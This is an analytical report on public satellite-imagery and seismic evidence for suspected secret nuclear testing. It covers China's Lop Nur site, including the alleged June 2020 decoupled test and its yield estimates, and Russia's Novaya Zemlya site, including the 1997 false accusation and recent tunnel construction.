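The deepest American test shaft in Nevada went down 2,500 feet, enough by this rule to contain an explosion of about 240 kilotons. Babiarz's figure of a third of a mile was a minimum depth, so the Chinese holes could in principle contain explosions larger than 85 kilotons.

Cost is another reason to link deep shafts with large tests. Under American practice, a device with a yield of a few hundred tons needs only about 600 feet of rock above it, so drilling three times as deep would waste money.

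The calculation gives only an upper limit, however, because a state can put a small device in a deep hole. It may want to, since extra depth reduces the ground movement that radar could detect. Cost doesn't rule out subcritical experiments either, although Nevada's former head of drilling gave it as the reason the United States never used vertical shafts for them. Drilling a new hole for each experiment would have been extremely expensive, but the United States didn't do that. It conducts the experiments in a Nevada laboratory roughly 960 feet underground, which workers reach by vertical shafts. A shaft at Lop Nur could lead to a similar laboratory.

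The modest height of the mountains at Lop Nur suggests that tests in its tunnels have low yields. The use of tunnels isn't enough to show this, because they can also be used for large tests. North Korea's largest explosion took place in a tunnel under a high mountain.

It is uncertain whether the holes in the eastern area are test shafts, and the link between depth and yield can't show whether they are. If they are, their purpose is probably to give China the option of a large test.

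### What the construction could be for

Shin and colleagues list several explanations for the drilling other than a nuclear test. Crews may have been looking for minerals, as a large potassium sulfate plant operates about 200 kilometers from the new area. They may have been studying how to clean up contaminated ground, since the base has worked on decontamination since 1996. Or they may have been investigating a site for nuclear waste, as China has drilled deep holes elsewhere in Xinjiang in search of one.

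But these civilian explanations don't explain the whole eastern area well. A mineral survey wouldn't need a covered tunnel entrance nearby, and a waste program would have little reason to choose canyons inside a weapons base. A better explanation is geological sampling to see whether the ground is suitable for future tests. The holes would then be part of a testing program, though they would not yet be test shafts.

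Crews could also use the area for non-nuclear explosions, for example to try out measuring equipment. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives meant to improve the detection of secret nuclear tests. In satellite images, preparations for such an experiment could look much like preparations for a small nuclear test.

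Subcritical experiments could plausibly explain the northern tunnels. China is widely thought to conduct them, and they would require the tunnels, explosives stores and steady traffic seen there. Arms Control Wonk (2023) suggested that the digging supported either such experiments or readiness to resume testing. Low-yield tests, such as the one alleged to have taken place in June 2020, would use the same tunnels and much of the same equipment, so the images can't rule them out.

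China has conducted far fewer nuclear tests than the United States or Russia, so it may have more to learn from explosions. Its submarine missiles can carry an estimated three warheads at most, while the main American submarine missile can carry eight. Smaller warheads would help close this gap. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in 2025 that China might need more subcritical experiments or "very low-yield supercritical testing" to gather data. Neither kind of experiment would normally require a hole a third of a mile deep.

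Full-scale tests would explain the drilling better, but China has not carried one out in the five years since the first rig appeared. The international monitoring network would almost certainly have detected an explosion of tens of kilotons. Five years would be a long delay if Chinese leaders had already decided on such a test in 2021.

Test readiness would explain both the drilling and the delay. Drilling is slow, so a state that finishes its shafts in advance can respond much faster if another country resumes testing. US intelligence officials told the *Times* that Xi Jinping might be hedging in this way and might not test unless the United States or Russia went first. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb and knew many of China's leading weapons scientists, also called the construction a hedge. Hedging seems the best explanation, but that is a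 judgment about intentions, since China could use the same shafts if its leader had already decided to test.

Analysts also disagree about how unusual the construction is. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that Russia and the United States had remained active at their sites "but nothing like this." *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes construction at the Russian and American sites as "equally intense." Neither source gives a measurement, such as the number of new buildings or the volume of excavated rock. The Nevada site has grown, and Nikkei reported that construction had nearly doubled the size of its subcritical laboratory. If Lop Nur stands out, it is probably because of the deep drilling rather than the amount of building.

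### Reports since 2025

*Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification* (Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, September 2025) counts about five tunnels at Lop Nur that China could use for tests, but describes the eastern area only as a "possible" new test area.

Two months later *The Washington Post* reported further growth, including a larger command center, more electrical equipment and large amounts of soil removed from the tunnels. Babiarz told the newspaper there had been a "dramatic expansion of overall testing capability" in five years. A summary published by WTMA, an American radio station, describes the two boreholes as "likely" meant for high-yield tests. In December, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) wrote more cautiously that the tunnels and shafts "might be" preparations for renewed testing.

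Babiarz has become more confident. In 2021 he called the purpose of the new tunnel unclear. In 2023 he said the overall indications were that China was preparing to test, although other experts in the same article saw no sign that a test was imminent. (The two views are compatible if "preparing" means building the ability to test.) In February 2026 the journalist Richard Stone reported in *Science* that Babiarz considered the two shafts "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield, as quoted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*. The published accounts still mention only two holes, both at sites Babiarz had found by 2022. The public evidence about the holes has changed much less than his wording, though he may have unpublished images that justify his greater confidence.

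Accounts also differ on the number of new tunnels. Stone mentions the excavation of three tunnels, while Zhao said that month that China had dug at least one new tunnel, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Stone may have included renewed digging in old tunnels. A reader who added up the figures in successive news stories could easily count the same tunnel two or three times.

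In September 2026 several outlets reported growth at seven Chinese nuclear sites, based on an investigation that the British newspaper *The Telegraph* published on 23 September. The summary in nuclear-news' *Revealed* (2026) mentions "testing areas" but does not name Lop Nur. It describes only two places, a plant thought to make plutonium parts for warheads and a 600-meter tube for testing how weapons withstand blasts, so it adds no evidence about Lop Nur.

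As of early December 2026, no analyst appears to have published images showing that a test at Lop Nur is close.

### China's response

China denies that it is preparing to break its moratorium. In 2021 a spokesman for its embassy in Washington declined to discuss the new tunnel but said China remained committed to the moratorium. In November 2023 China joined a group of developing countries in expressing "serious concern" about any preparations for nuclear tests. A month later the Foreign Ministry dismissed questions about the construction as "clutching at shadows," called claims of a Chinese nuclear threat "utterly irresponsible," and told critics to look at American policy instead.

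Chinese officials have good grounds for criticizing the United States, where senior members of the first Trump administration discussed in 2020 whether to resume nuclear testing, but that criticism doesn't explain the drilling at Lop Nur. The German foreign policy institute SWP (2026) notes that Beijing has not responded to calls for more openness about its nuclear activities.

China could support its denial without opening the tunnels to inspectors. For example, it could state the diameter and purpose of the two holes, or publish a record of the rock the drills went through. Outside analysts could then compare these details with the size of the rigs, the waste rock and the later use of the sites.

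## Does imagery support the claim that China tested in June 2020?

The published images neither support nor refute the claim. The only detailed comparison uses images of one part of Lop Nur taken three months before the alleged test and three days after it, and shows no significant change. A seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a small event from the region that day, but independent seismologists cannot tell whether it was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one. Accepting the accusation means relying largely on intelligence that the United States has not released.

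### From concern to accusation

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China was still using explosive containment chambers at its test site. These are strong steel vessels that contain the debris from small explosions. According to Liang, the State Department reported in August that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018." That wording could cover permitted subcritical experiments, and the department did not conclude that China had violated the test ban. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) says the department was concerned about "several nuclear tests," a stronger claim than the department made.

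The department's next full report came out in June 2020. In it, the department repeated its April concerns about excavation and possible year-round operation, cited the containment chambers, and complained that China frequently blocked data from the monitoring stations on its territory. Christopher Ford, who oversaw the department's arms control work at the time, points out in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that officials drafted and cleared this report before 22 June, so its concerns can't have come from the alleged test. He adds that a classified annex contained more information about China.

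Thomas DiNanno, who now holds Ford's old post, made the direct accusation at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 (DiNanno, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*, 2026). He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave no yield for the June 2020 test, although a reader could easily combine the two statements and assume that it was that large.

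Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich time. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to tell the broadcaster NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, according to OPB. At the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, he used the weaker phrase "a probable explosion," Newsday reported.

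When PISM reviewed the accusation on 17 February, no other government had confirmed it. In March, United24 Media cited a *Washington Post* report that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very-low-yield tests in recent years. A June 2020 test would then be one of several, but the United24 account gives no dates or measurements for the others.

China has consistently denied the accusation and says that Washington wants a pretext to resume its own tests. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that the CTBTO had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That argument weakened a week later, when the CTBTO disclosed two small seismic events. Asked about them, the ministry's spokesperson called the accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless," in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson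 Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*. SWP counts Beijing's lack of a convincing alternative explanation against it. But if the signals came from a small earthquake, Chinese officials may know no more about it than anyone else.

### Two images, 91 days apart

Rodgers and Bermudez, writing for CSIS, had few commercial images from the period. They compared two from the satellite company Vantor, taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020. Both cover the northern tunnel area, including Tunnel 5, the one dug after 2000. The analysts found no significant activity in either image and no significant changes between them.

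The analysts concluded that the two images could neither support nor disprove the US allegation. Lop Nur is large, and China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in the area shown without leaving visible signs.

Even so, the northern tunnels were the sensible place to look. No one has reported work in the eastern area before October 2020, and China had used the northern tunnels for its smaller underground tests.

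The comparison's weakness is its timing. Between the two images, a crew could have arrived in April, wired and sealed a tunnel, and left by mid-June. The later image would still show roads and piles of rock, but not the trucks, trailers and cables. The March 2020 baseline is also late. If workers did the heavy digging in 2019, the results were already visible by then, and the June image would show no change.

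The June image is more useful as a check for activity after an explosion. Vehicles and equipment stood outside Nevada's P-Tunnel in the days after the chemical explosion of October 2023. One might expect similar activity three days after a test at Lop Nur, as scientists recover instruments and check for leaks. The quiet scene on 25 June therefore counts against a test in these tunnels, but only slightly, because the Americans had announced their explosion and had no reason to hide their vehicles.

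Rodgers and Bermudez also searched several geological databases for seismic activity at Lop Nur on 22 June and found none. The closest match was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometers away, at 6:38 p.m. local time, which they rightly dismissed. They wrote before Yeaw gave the time and magnitude of the alleged test and before the CTBTO disclosed its two events. Their seismic finding is therefore out of date, but the new information doesn't affect their reading of the images.

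### What the seismic stations recorded

The CTBTO made two statements that can be reconciled, though they seem to contradict each other. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The first statement responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tons, and these events were far smaller. Still, Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organization did not mention them the first time.

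Floyd's approximate coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometers apart and, as Osugi notes, well over 100 kilometers from the test site. These distances don't rule out a test there, because the locations are very uncertain. The data come from a single station, PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. Seismologists normally locate an event by comparing its arrival times at several stations. With only one, they have to estimate the direction the waves came from and judge the distance from the delay between faster and slower waves. At 700 kilometers, a 5-degree error in direction alone moves the location by about 60 kilometers.

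NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specializes in detecting nuclear tests, independently found the same signal but said that it could not pin down the location. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces strong shear waves as well. NORSAR found that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as one would expect of an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same at a single station, depending on how the fault is oriented. NORSAR said that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

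Yeaw's argument for an explosion uses the same kind of comparison with past events. In a speech quoted by Fine Day Radio, he also said the signal indicated "a single fire explosion, not typical of mining explosions." Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, which spreads out the signal. His point is a fair reason to doubt an ordinary quarry blast, but it does not rule out a single chemical charge or a small earthquake.

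SWP goes further than the seismologists. It says two distinguishable explosions took place beneath the Lop Nur test site, in a pattern that matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. It explains the second signal as the collapse of the test cavity. If so, the two events happened in the same place. The CTBTO's coordinates don't show this, but they are too uncertain to rule it out. Yeaw spoke of only one explosion. A collapse would also be a sign of imperfect decoupling, since decoupling works best when the cavity walls flex without breaking. SWP itself concedes that the seismic evidence is inconclusive, which is hard to reconcile with its more definite statements about the two signals.

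*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) is the most extensive public search of the seismic data. The CTBTO's normal catalog misses many events below about magnitude 4 in this part of China, so Kitov used the same signal-matching method as at Punggye-ri, with 76 known events as patterns. This method can lower the detection threshold by an order of magnitude. News reports had not made clear which time zone the date referred to, so he searched the data from 21 to 23 June.

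The search covered an area of roughly 750 by 780 kilometers and produced 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, and most came from places where earlier events had occurred. Kitov inferred that mining and other industry caused most of them, and he did not identify any as a nuclear test. The catalog contained only one event in the area on 22 June, at 10:38 Greenwich time, almost certainly the one that Rodgers and Bermudez had dismissed. Kitov also considered it too strong to be the alleged test.

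These results show that the standard catalog misses several events in this region on an ordinary day, many of them probably industrial explosions. But the search is poor evidence that nothing happened at Lop Nur. The method works best when a known event lies close to the one being sought, and Kitov's examples came from a catalog beginning in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test. Also, an automatic program produced the 30 events, and Kitov notes that analysts would still have to review them.

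### How large an explosion could decoupling hide?

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, so much of the shock wave passes straight into it. If the device hangs in the middle of a large cavity, most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas around it. The pressure is spread over a much larger area of rock, and if the cavity is big enough, its walls bend and spring back. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller this makes the apparent yield.

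To apply it, one first needs the yield that would produce the recorded magnitude without a cavity. Seismologists often use a relation fitted to Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan, with the yield in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

For a magnitude of 2.75, this gives:

yield = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons

This yield estimate is rough because most of the Soviet tests were hundreds or thousands of times larger, and the relation must be extrapolated far below them to reach a few tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of 2.5. If magnitude rises more steeply with yield for very small explosions, with a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.75, the estimate becomes 20 tons.

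Other estimates are similar. According to Ford, Yeaw put the figure at 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 tons for a conventional one, assuming no decoupling. Osugi reports a NORSAR range of 3 to 15 tons, while NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR that the figure might be tens of tons.

The table multiplies these starting points by three sets of decoupling factors. The factors for hard rock and salt come from the 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. Kitov takes the lower factors, for tunnel-shaped cavities, from experiments with chemical explosives.

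| Yield without decoupling | Tunnel-shaped cavity (5 to 10) | Large cavity in hard rock (20 to 40) | Cavity in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | 15 to 30 tons | 60 to 120 tons | 210 tons |
| 5.4 tons | 27 to 54 tons | 110 to 220 tons | 380 tons |
| 10 tons | 50 to 100 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons | 75 to 150 tons | 300 to 600 tons | 1,050 tons |

The same tremor could come from a nuclear explosion of 3 tons or one of several hundred tons. Analysts can't tell from the seismic record which decoupling factor to use, or whether there was a cavity at all. The figure of "hundreds of tons" depends on the US statement that China used decoupling, and no separate evidence of that is public.

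SWP overlooks this dependence. It multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, then treats that yield as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because permitted weapons experiments involve smaller blasts. But the estimate is that high only if one assumes decoupling, and the main reason to assume decoupling is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test.

A small explosion without a cavity would fit the seismic data just as well, and it would still break the zero-yield standard if it was nuclear. One explanation Rodgers and Bermudez suggest is an accident during a safety test, in which engineers set off a warhead's conventional explosive at a single point to confirm that no nuclear explosion follows. American safety tests sometimes had higher yields than expected, and one in December 1957 produced about 500 tons. A Chinese safety test that went slightly wrong could have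 produced a yield of a few tons in an ordinary tunnel.

### Would the digging have been visible?

A state that wants to muffle an explosion of hundreds of tons has to dig out a large chamber, and the rock has to go somewhere. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 meters for a cavity that could hide a one-kiloton explosion. The volume needed is roughly proportional to the yield, and the spoil again swells by a factor of about 1.5. For 110 to 220 tons, the middle row of hard-rock estimates nearest the formula's result, the calculation is:

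cavity for 1 kiloton = 4/3 × π × (20 m)³ ≈ 33,500 m³

cavity for 110 to 220 tons ≈ 3,700 to 7,400 m³ (a radius of 10 to 12 meters)

loose spoil ≈ 5,500 to 11,000 m³

A pile of this spoil averaging 5 meters deep would cover 1,100 to 2,200 square meters, or a square 33 to 47 meters on a side. It would be about 65 to 95 pixels across in an image with 50-centimeter pixels. If workers dumped the spoil in one place outside the tunnel, an analyst comparing images from before and after the digging would almost certainly notice it.

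This gives the CSIS comparison more value than its cautious wording suggests. It is unlikely that a crew dug such a cavity in the northern area between late March and late June 2020 and left the rock at the entrance, because Rodgers and Bermudez should have seen the pile grow. The comparison doesn't rule out a cavity dug in 2019 or earlier, and a well-planned program would probably have finished digging long before the test. Workers could also have spread the rock thinly or put it in a disused tunnel.

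A better check would be to measure the spoil piles at each tunnel in images from about 2017 to March 2020. No one appears to have published such a measurement. Even a clear increase would be ambiguous, because digging 230 to 460 meters of tunnel 4 meters wide and 4 meters high would also produce 3,700 to 7,400 cubic meters of rock, and satellite images cannot show the shape of the space it came from. But if the piles hardly grew, that would be real evidence against a newly dug cavity for an explosion of hundreds of tons.

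A lack of visible signs in imagery would not be evidence against a test of 5 or 10 tons without decoupling. Such a test could use an existing tunnel. Based on scaling from North Korea's tests, an explosion of that size 180 meters underground would raise the surface by less than a millimeter.

### Salt lake or granite?

Rodgers and Bermudez say that Lop Nur is "built into a salt lake" and is therefore geologically suitable for decoupling. Salt is indeed the best material for it. The highest decoupling factor on record, 70, comes from the American test Sterling, in which engineers set off a nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. Thick salt also keeps radioactive gas from escaping.

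The remark confuses the lake with the test site. The dry lake that gives Lop Nur its name does contain salt, but Liang reports that China conducted its tests in granite and other types of rock. The tunnels that Rodgers and Bermudez examined run into mountains. Salt in a nearby lake bed does not help a crew working in granite, so the factor for these tunnels is 20 to 40 at best. China could in principle have built a cavity in salt elsewhere in the region, if the deposits there are thick enough, but no one has published images of such a project. The CTBTO's coordinates lie southeast of the tunnels, roughly toward the lake, but they are too uncertain to justify placing the alleged test there.

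Hard rock also makes it harder to contain the gas. Kitov argues that radioactive material could seep through cracks to the surface. Detecting it would depend on how much gas escapes, where the wind carries it and whether a sampling station lies in its path, so Kitov's claim that a seismically invisible test would still be easy to detect is too strong. Osugi notes that no one has announced detecting radioactive material from June 2020. This is modest evidence against a large test in cracked granite, but much weaker evidence against a test of a few tons deep in a well-sealed tunnel, especially if China was withholding data collected at its own stations, as the State Department complained.

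The National Academies report adds the practical objection that engineers can't be sure in advance how well a particular cavity will muffle a particular explosion. If a state needed to reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 40 to stay hidden and got only a factor of 10, the apparent yield would be four times what it had planned for. Chinese engineers could have reduced this risk by practicing with chemical explosives or starting with small yields.

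### The case for believing the accusation anyway

Ford finds the US claims highly credible, mainly because they include information that seismic data couldn't have provided. DiNanno and Yeaw said that China had been preparing for tests of a designated size. Seismometers can't detect such preparations, so Ford concludes that the two have other intelligence. He also argues that the 2019 and 2020 statements show a concern that predates both the alleged test and President Trump's October 2025 announcement about resuming testing.

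The argument is reasonable up to a point. Governments have sources they can't publish, and it would be odd for officials to pick out one faint tremor among many if nothing else had drawn their attention to it. But the earlier statements concerned activity at Lop Nur in general, and some of that activity points to much smaller experiments. By Ford's account, Soviet containment chambers were designed for up to 50 kilograms of TNT equivalent. Even a 5-ton explosion would be 100 times as large. Such chambers are therefore a reason to suspect tiny experiments at Lop Nur, but they are little evidence of an explosion big enough to be detected in Kazakhstan.

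Ford also has a stake in the question. He helped prepare the 2020 report, once supervised DiNanno, and has recommended for years that the United States carry out small tests of its own. He could still be right, but his confidence rests partly on material his readers cannot check.

### The American imitation of a decoupled test

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in P-Tunnel at its Nevada site to learn how to recognize a decoupled explosion. The NNSA, the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, described such an explosion as the type of test that the United States "determined that China conducted in June 2020" (NNSA, 2026). The agency thus presented as settled what Yeaw had called a "probable explosion," but it gave no new evidence about the event. The Reuters report *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blasts*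 (Singh, 2026) called the claim an allegation and included China's denial.

Besides seismic waves, the researchers recorded low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and the weather. They also released tracers, substances that behave like the radioactive gases from a nuclear test, to see how they spread. The agency will use the data to check its computer models and improve its detection software. It did not state the amount of explosive or give any results.

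The experiment belongs to a series of seven that includes the October 2023 explosion in the same tunnel. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that the 2023 experiment used 16.3 metric tons of chemical explosives in an underground chamber, and that the researchers expect the chamber's size and shape to affect the signals. Comparing several chambers should help them estimate the decoupling factor for hard rock. Published values range from 20 to 40, which leaves the yield uncertain by a factor of two.

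Such data could also help analysts interpret the June 2020 event. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have given US analysts a better understanding of signals they had already recorded, which would explain why DiNanno was much more definite than earlier officials. That guess is plausible, but no official has confirmed it. New experiments also can't supply the recordings from a second and third station that NORSAR would need to locate the source.

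The Nevada series also shows that a state can have a lawful reason to set off a large single charge inside a test tunnel. By Yeaw's own figures, about 5 tons of conventional explosive in contact with hard rock, less than a third of what the Americans used in 2023, would account for the signal recorded in Kazakhstan. China has not said that it carried out such an experiment. Even if the treaty had been in force, China would not have been expected to announce an explosion that small, because the notification measure Osugi describes applies to explosions above 300 tons.

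## What does imagery show about suspected Russian testing at Novaya Zemlya?

Published images show that Russia has repaired tunnels and put up new buildings at its Arctic test site, but not whether it has carried out secret tests there. In its main public statements accusing Russia since 2019, the United States has given no date, tunnel or yield, so analysts can't look for images from the right day. It did give an exact date for the alleged Chinese test. An earlier accusation against Russia also included a date, 16 August 1997, but it was wrong. The mistake arose partly because US officials had seen satellite images that looked like test preparations.

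### The tunnels near Severny

The Matochkin Strait divides Novaya Zemlya into two main islands. Severny, the test site's support settlement, lies on the strait, and the test tunnels run into mountains along the valleys south and west of the settlement. The Soviet military called this area Zone B. Shin and colleagues counted 33 nuclear tests in its tunnels and found no maintained tunnels elsewhere on the archipelago, so they consider Zone B the only plausible place for a new underground test. The archipelago's one airport, Rogachevo, is far to the south, near the headquarters at Belushya Guba.

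Some of the Soviet underground tests at Novaya Zemlya changed the landscape. The largest, in September 1973, had a yield of several megatons and brought down a mountainside, which blocked a valley and created a lake. A low-yield test would not cause changes on that scale.

Darkness and cloud make the site hard to photograph. For their annotated tour, Jeffrey Lewis and Anne Pellegrino used a background picture pieced together from Planet images taken from July to September 2017. The Soviet Union conducted most of its Zone B tests between August and October, probably because of the weather, and optical satellites still get useful light in those months.

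### The false alarm of August 1997

On 18 August 1997 the CIA told senior US officials in a classified alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test two days earlier. The State Department then summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, according to Smith (1997) in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. Newspapers reported the accusation at the end of the month.

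US officials had reason to suspect a test before seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 on the morning of 16 August. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) collects press reports that satellites had observed trucks and helicopters at the site, and technicians lowering equipment, plugging holes and stringing cables. Other reports called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for test preparations.

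The mistake in locating the tremor is explained by van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*. As a rule of thumb, the delay between compressional and shear waves gives the distance to the source:

distance ≈ 8 km × seconds between the two arrivals

The delay recorded at a single station shows how far away a tremor was, but not in which direction. The United States relied on a station in southern Finland that was almost the same distance from the test site and the tremor. The delay therefore matched the one from the last Soviet test, in October 1990, and analysts inferred the tremor came from the same place.

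Data from another station, at Kevo in northern Finland, showed that the tremor had not come from the test site. Richards and Kim (1997) found that the delay between the P and S waves there was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test. By the rule of thumb, this put the tremor some 64 kilometers farther from the station. Their more exact distances differ by 79 kilometers. The tremor came from beneath about 400 meters of water in the Kara Sea, roughly 100 kilometers from the test site. It also had the relatively strong shear waves of an earthquake, and an aftershock followed about four hours later.

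Much of this information was available before the accusation became public. The data center then being set up for the test ban treaty had located the tremor automatically within about an hour. On 21 August Frode Ringdal, the director of NORSAR, told the Pentagon by fax that the tremor was offshore and at least 100 kilometers from the test site. A week later, The Washington Times still cited Pentagon officials who said early data had given "high confidence" in a nuclear test of 100 to 1,000 tons. Sykes calculated that even if the tremor had been a nuclear explosion at the site, its yield would have been only about 50 tons. The higher estimates hadn't allowed for the unusually strong signals that Scandinavian stations record from the region.

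Russia had correctly said that the tremor came from beneath the Kara Sea, but a spokesman for its atomic ministry told Bellona (1997) that the magnitude was only 1 to 2. Arms Control Today reported that the atomic energy minister also acknowledged "hydrodynamic experiments" at the test site.

In November the CIA withdrew its claim after four outside experts reviewed the evidence. It said the tremor was not nuclear and was almost certainly unconnected with the test site. But Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that the agency still would not say whether the tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. The experts agreed that Russia had conducted weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August. Pellegrino (2019), in *Satellite Imagery to Map Russia’s Underground Nuclear Test Site on Novaya Zemlya*, identifies the activity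 as preparation for a subcritical experiment on 14 August.

US analysts had therefore been right that Russia was preparing something, but they used the activity to explain a tremor that had a different cause. Sharper images would probably not have helped, because subcritical experiments use much of the same equipment as nuclear tests.

The coincidence was less remarkable than it seemed. Russian researchers wrote that the site could support five or six subcritical experiments a year. If each involved two weeks of visible activity, the site would look busy about a fifth of the time. Sykes lists five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 that the Pentagon had treated as suspicious or problematic. The chance that at least one of five earthquakes would fall in a busy period is:

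1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The two-week figure is a guess, but even with one week the chance would be about 40 percent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* mentions a similar scare in March 1996, when satellite and seismic intelligence led some US officials to suspect a Russian test.

### The accusation since 2019

The next major US accusation, which did not depend on a publicly identified tremor, came on 29 May 2019. Robert Ashley of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia "probably is not adhering to its nuclear testing moratorium" in a way consistent with zero yield. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* called this a significant shift from recent US assessments. Ashley also complained that Russia had been unwilling to affirm that it was complying with the treaty, according to RFE/RL. When the audience questioned him, he seemed to retreat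 to a claim about Russia's capabilities, according to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment.

Two weeks later, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley's Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019) went further, saying that Russia "has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield." Even this wording is ambiguous if taken literally, because permitted subcritical experiments also release a little fission energy. The State Department's April 2022 compliance report, as quoted by Shin and colleagues, said more clearly that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the zero-yield standard. The April 2023 report also raised concerns about Russia's lack of openness.

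Russia says all its work at the site complies with its international agreements. Its Defense Ministry describes the work as "non-nuclear explosive experiments" to keep the arsenal safe and reliable.

People sometimes cite the 1997 mistake as a reason to doubt the later accusation, and Arms Control Wonk (2019) mentioned it when Ashley spoke. The mistake is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the later claim is false, since US agencies may have intelligence from other years and of other kinds.

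Other experts doubted that Russia would have cheated on a significant scale. They argued that Russian warheads have robust designs, so small tests would bring little benefit compared with the political damage of being caught. Ashley thought the benefit was larger, and said that testing appeared to have helped Russia develop new short-range nuclear weapons and manage its stockpile.

Seismic monitoring limits how large any secret tests could have been. Richards and Kim concluded in 1997 that stations could monitor the site down to magnitude 3 or lower. They estimated that magnitude 3 corresponds to a yield of about 50 tons for an explosion in close contact with rock, or a few kilotons for one fully decoupled, or muffled, by a large cavity. An undetected test would therefore probably have been very small or decoupled.

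### Repairs, new buildings and six usable tunnels

Analysts have followed construction in Zone B for more than a decade. In spring 2013 Russia began building a new tunnel and four buildings, which Lewis and Pellegrino thought might be a dedicated site for subcritical experiments. In 2016 it started replacing buildings at Severny. That summer, crews repaired the entrance of an unused tunnel about 15 kilometers away in D-11, an area the Soviet Union had been developing for tests when the Cold War ended.

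Construction became more noticeable between 2021 and 2023. CNN published images from Lewis's group showing ships and containers at Severny's port and extensive building work. Arms Control Wonk described at least two new buildings, one of them the largest at the site, and said there had been no construction on this scale since testing ended. Russia might be planning to bring in more staff or operate the site all year.

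From July 2023 to March 2024, Shin and colleagues found six tunnel sites, each with one or two entrances, that appeared usable from the outside. The table uses their names for the sites because the official names are unknown or incomplete.

| Site | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| Suspected Subcritical Test Site | Vehicles on at least six occasions; about 18 boxes or containers near a tunnel and 15 near a barracks |
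| Other Active Site | New barracks and tanks, concrete mixers, mine carts |
| Maintained Site No. 1 | Some vehicles; a cable or pipe to the suspected subcritical site |
| Maintained Sites No. 2 and No. 3 | Vehicles on at least three occasions from July to September; no visible growth in spoil |
| Maintained Site No. 4 | No activity; probably never used for a nuclear test |

Maintained Site No. 1 is only about 2 kilometers from Severny, and Shin and colleagues thought that would probably rule out tests above a very low yield. This doesn't settle the US accusation, which could concern tests that small.

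Shin and colleagues reported none of the signs they would have expected before a test: a large amount of fresh spoil, heavy mining machinery, extra instrument cables, and trailers with recording equipment. "Usable" refers to the entrances and roads, not the condition of the tunnels inside. Shin and colleagues later repeated the figure of about six tunnels in a conference presentation.

ROLES reported that fresh soil, possibly from a test tunnel, appeared in summer 2024, and that a significant amount more appeared in September. It suggested that extensive underground work could be in progress, but that the soil might instead have come from surface digging nearby. ROLES warned against concluding that Russia was about to resume testing. It also called the activity "unprecedented," which is very unlikely to be accurate because the Soviet Union dug more than 30 test tunnels there.

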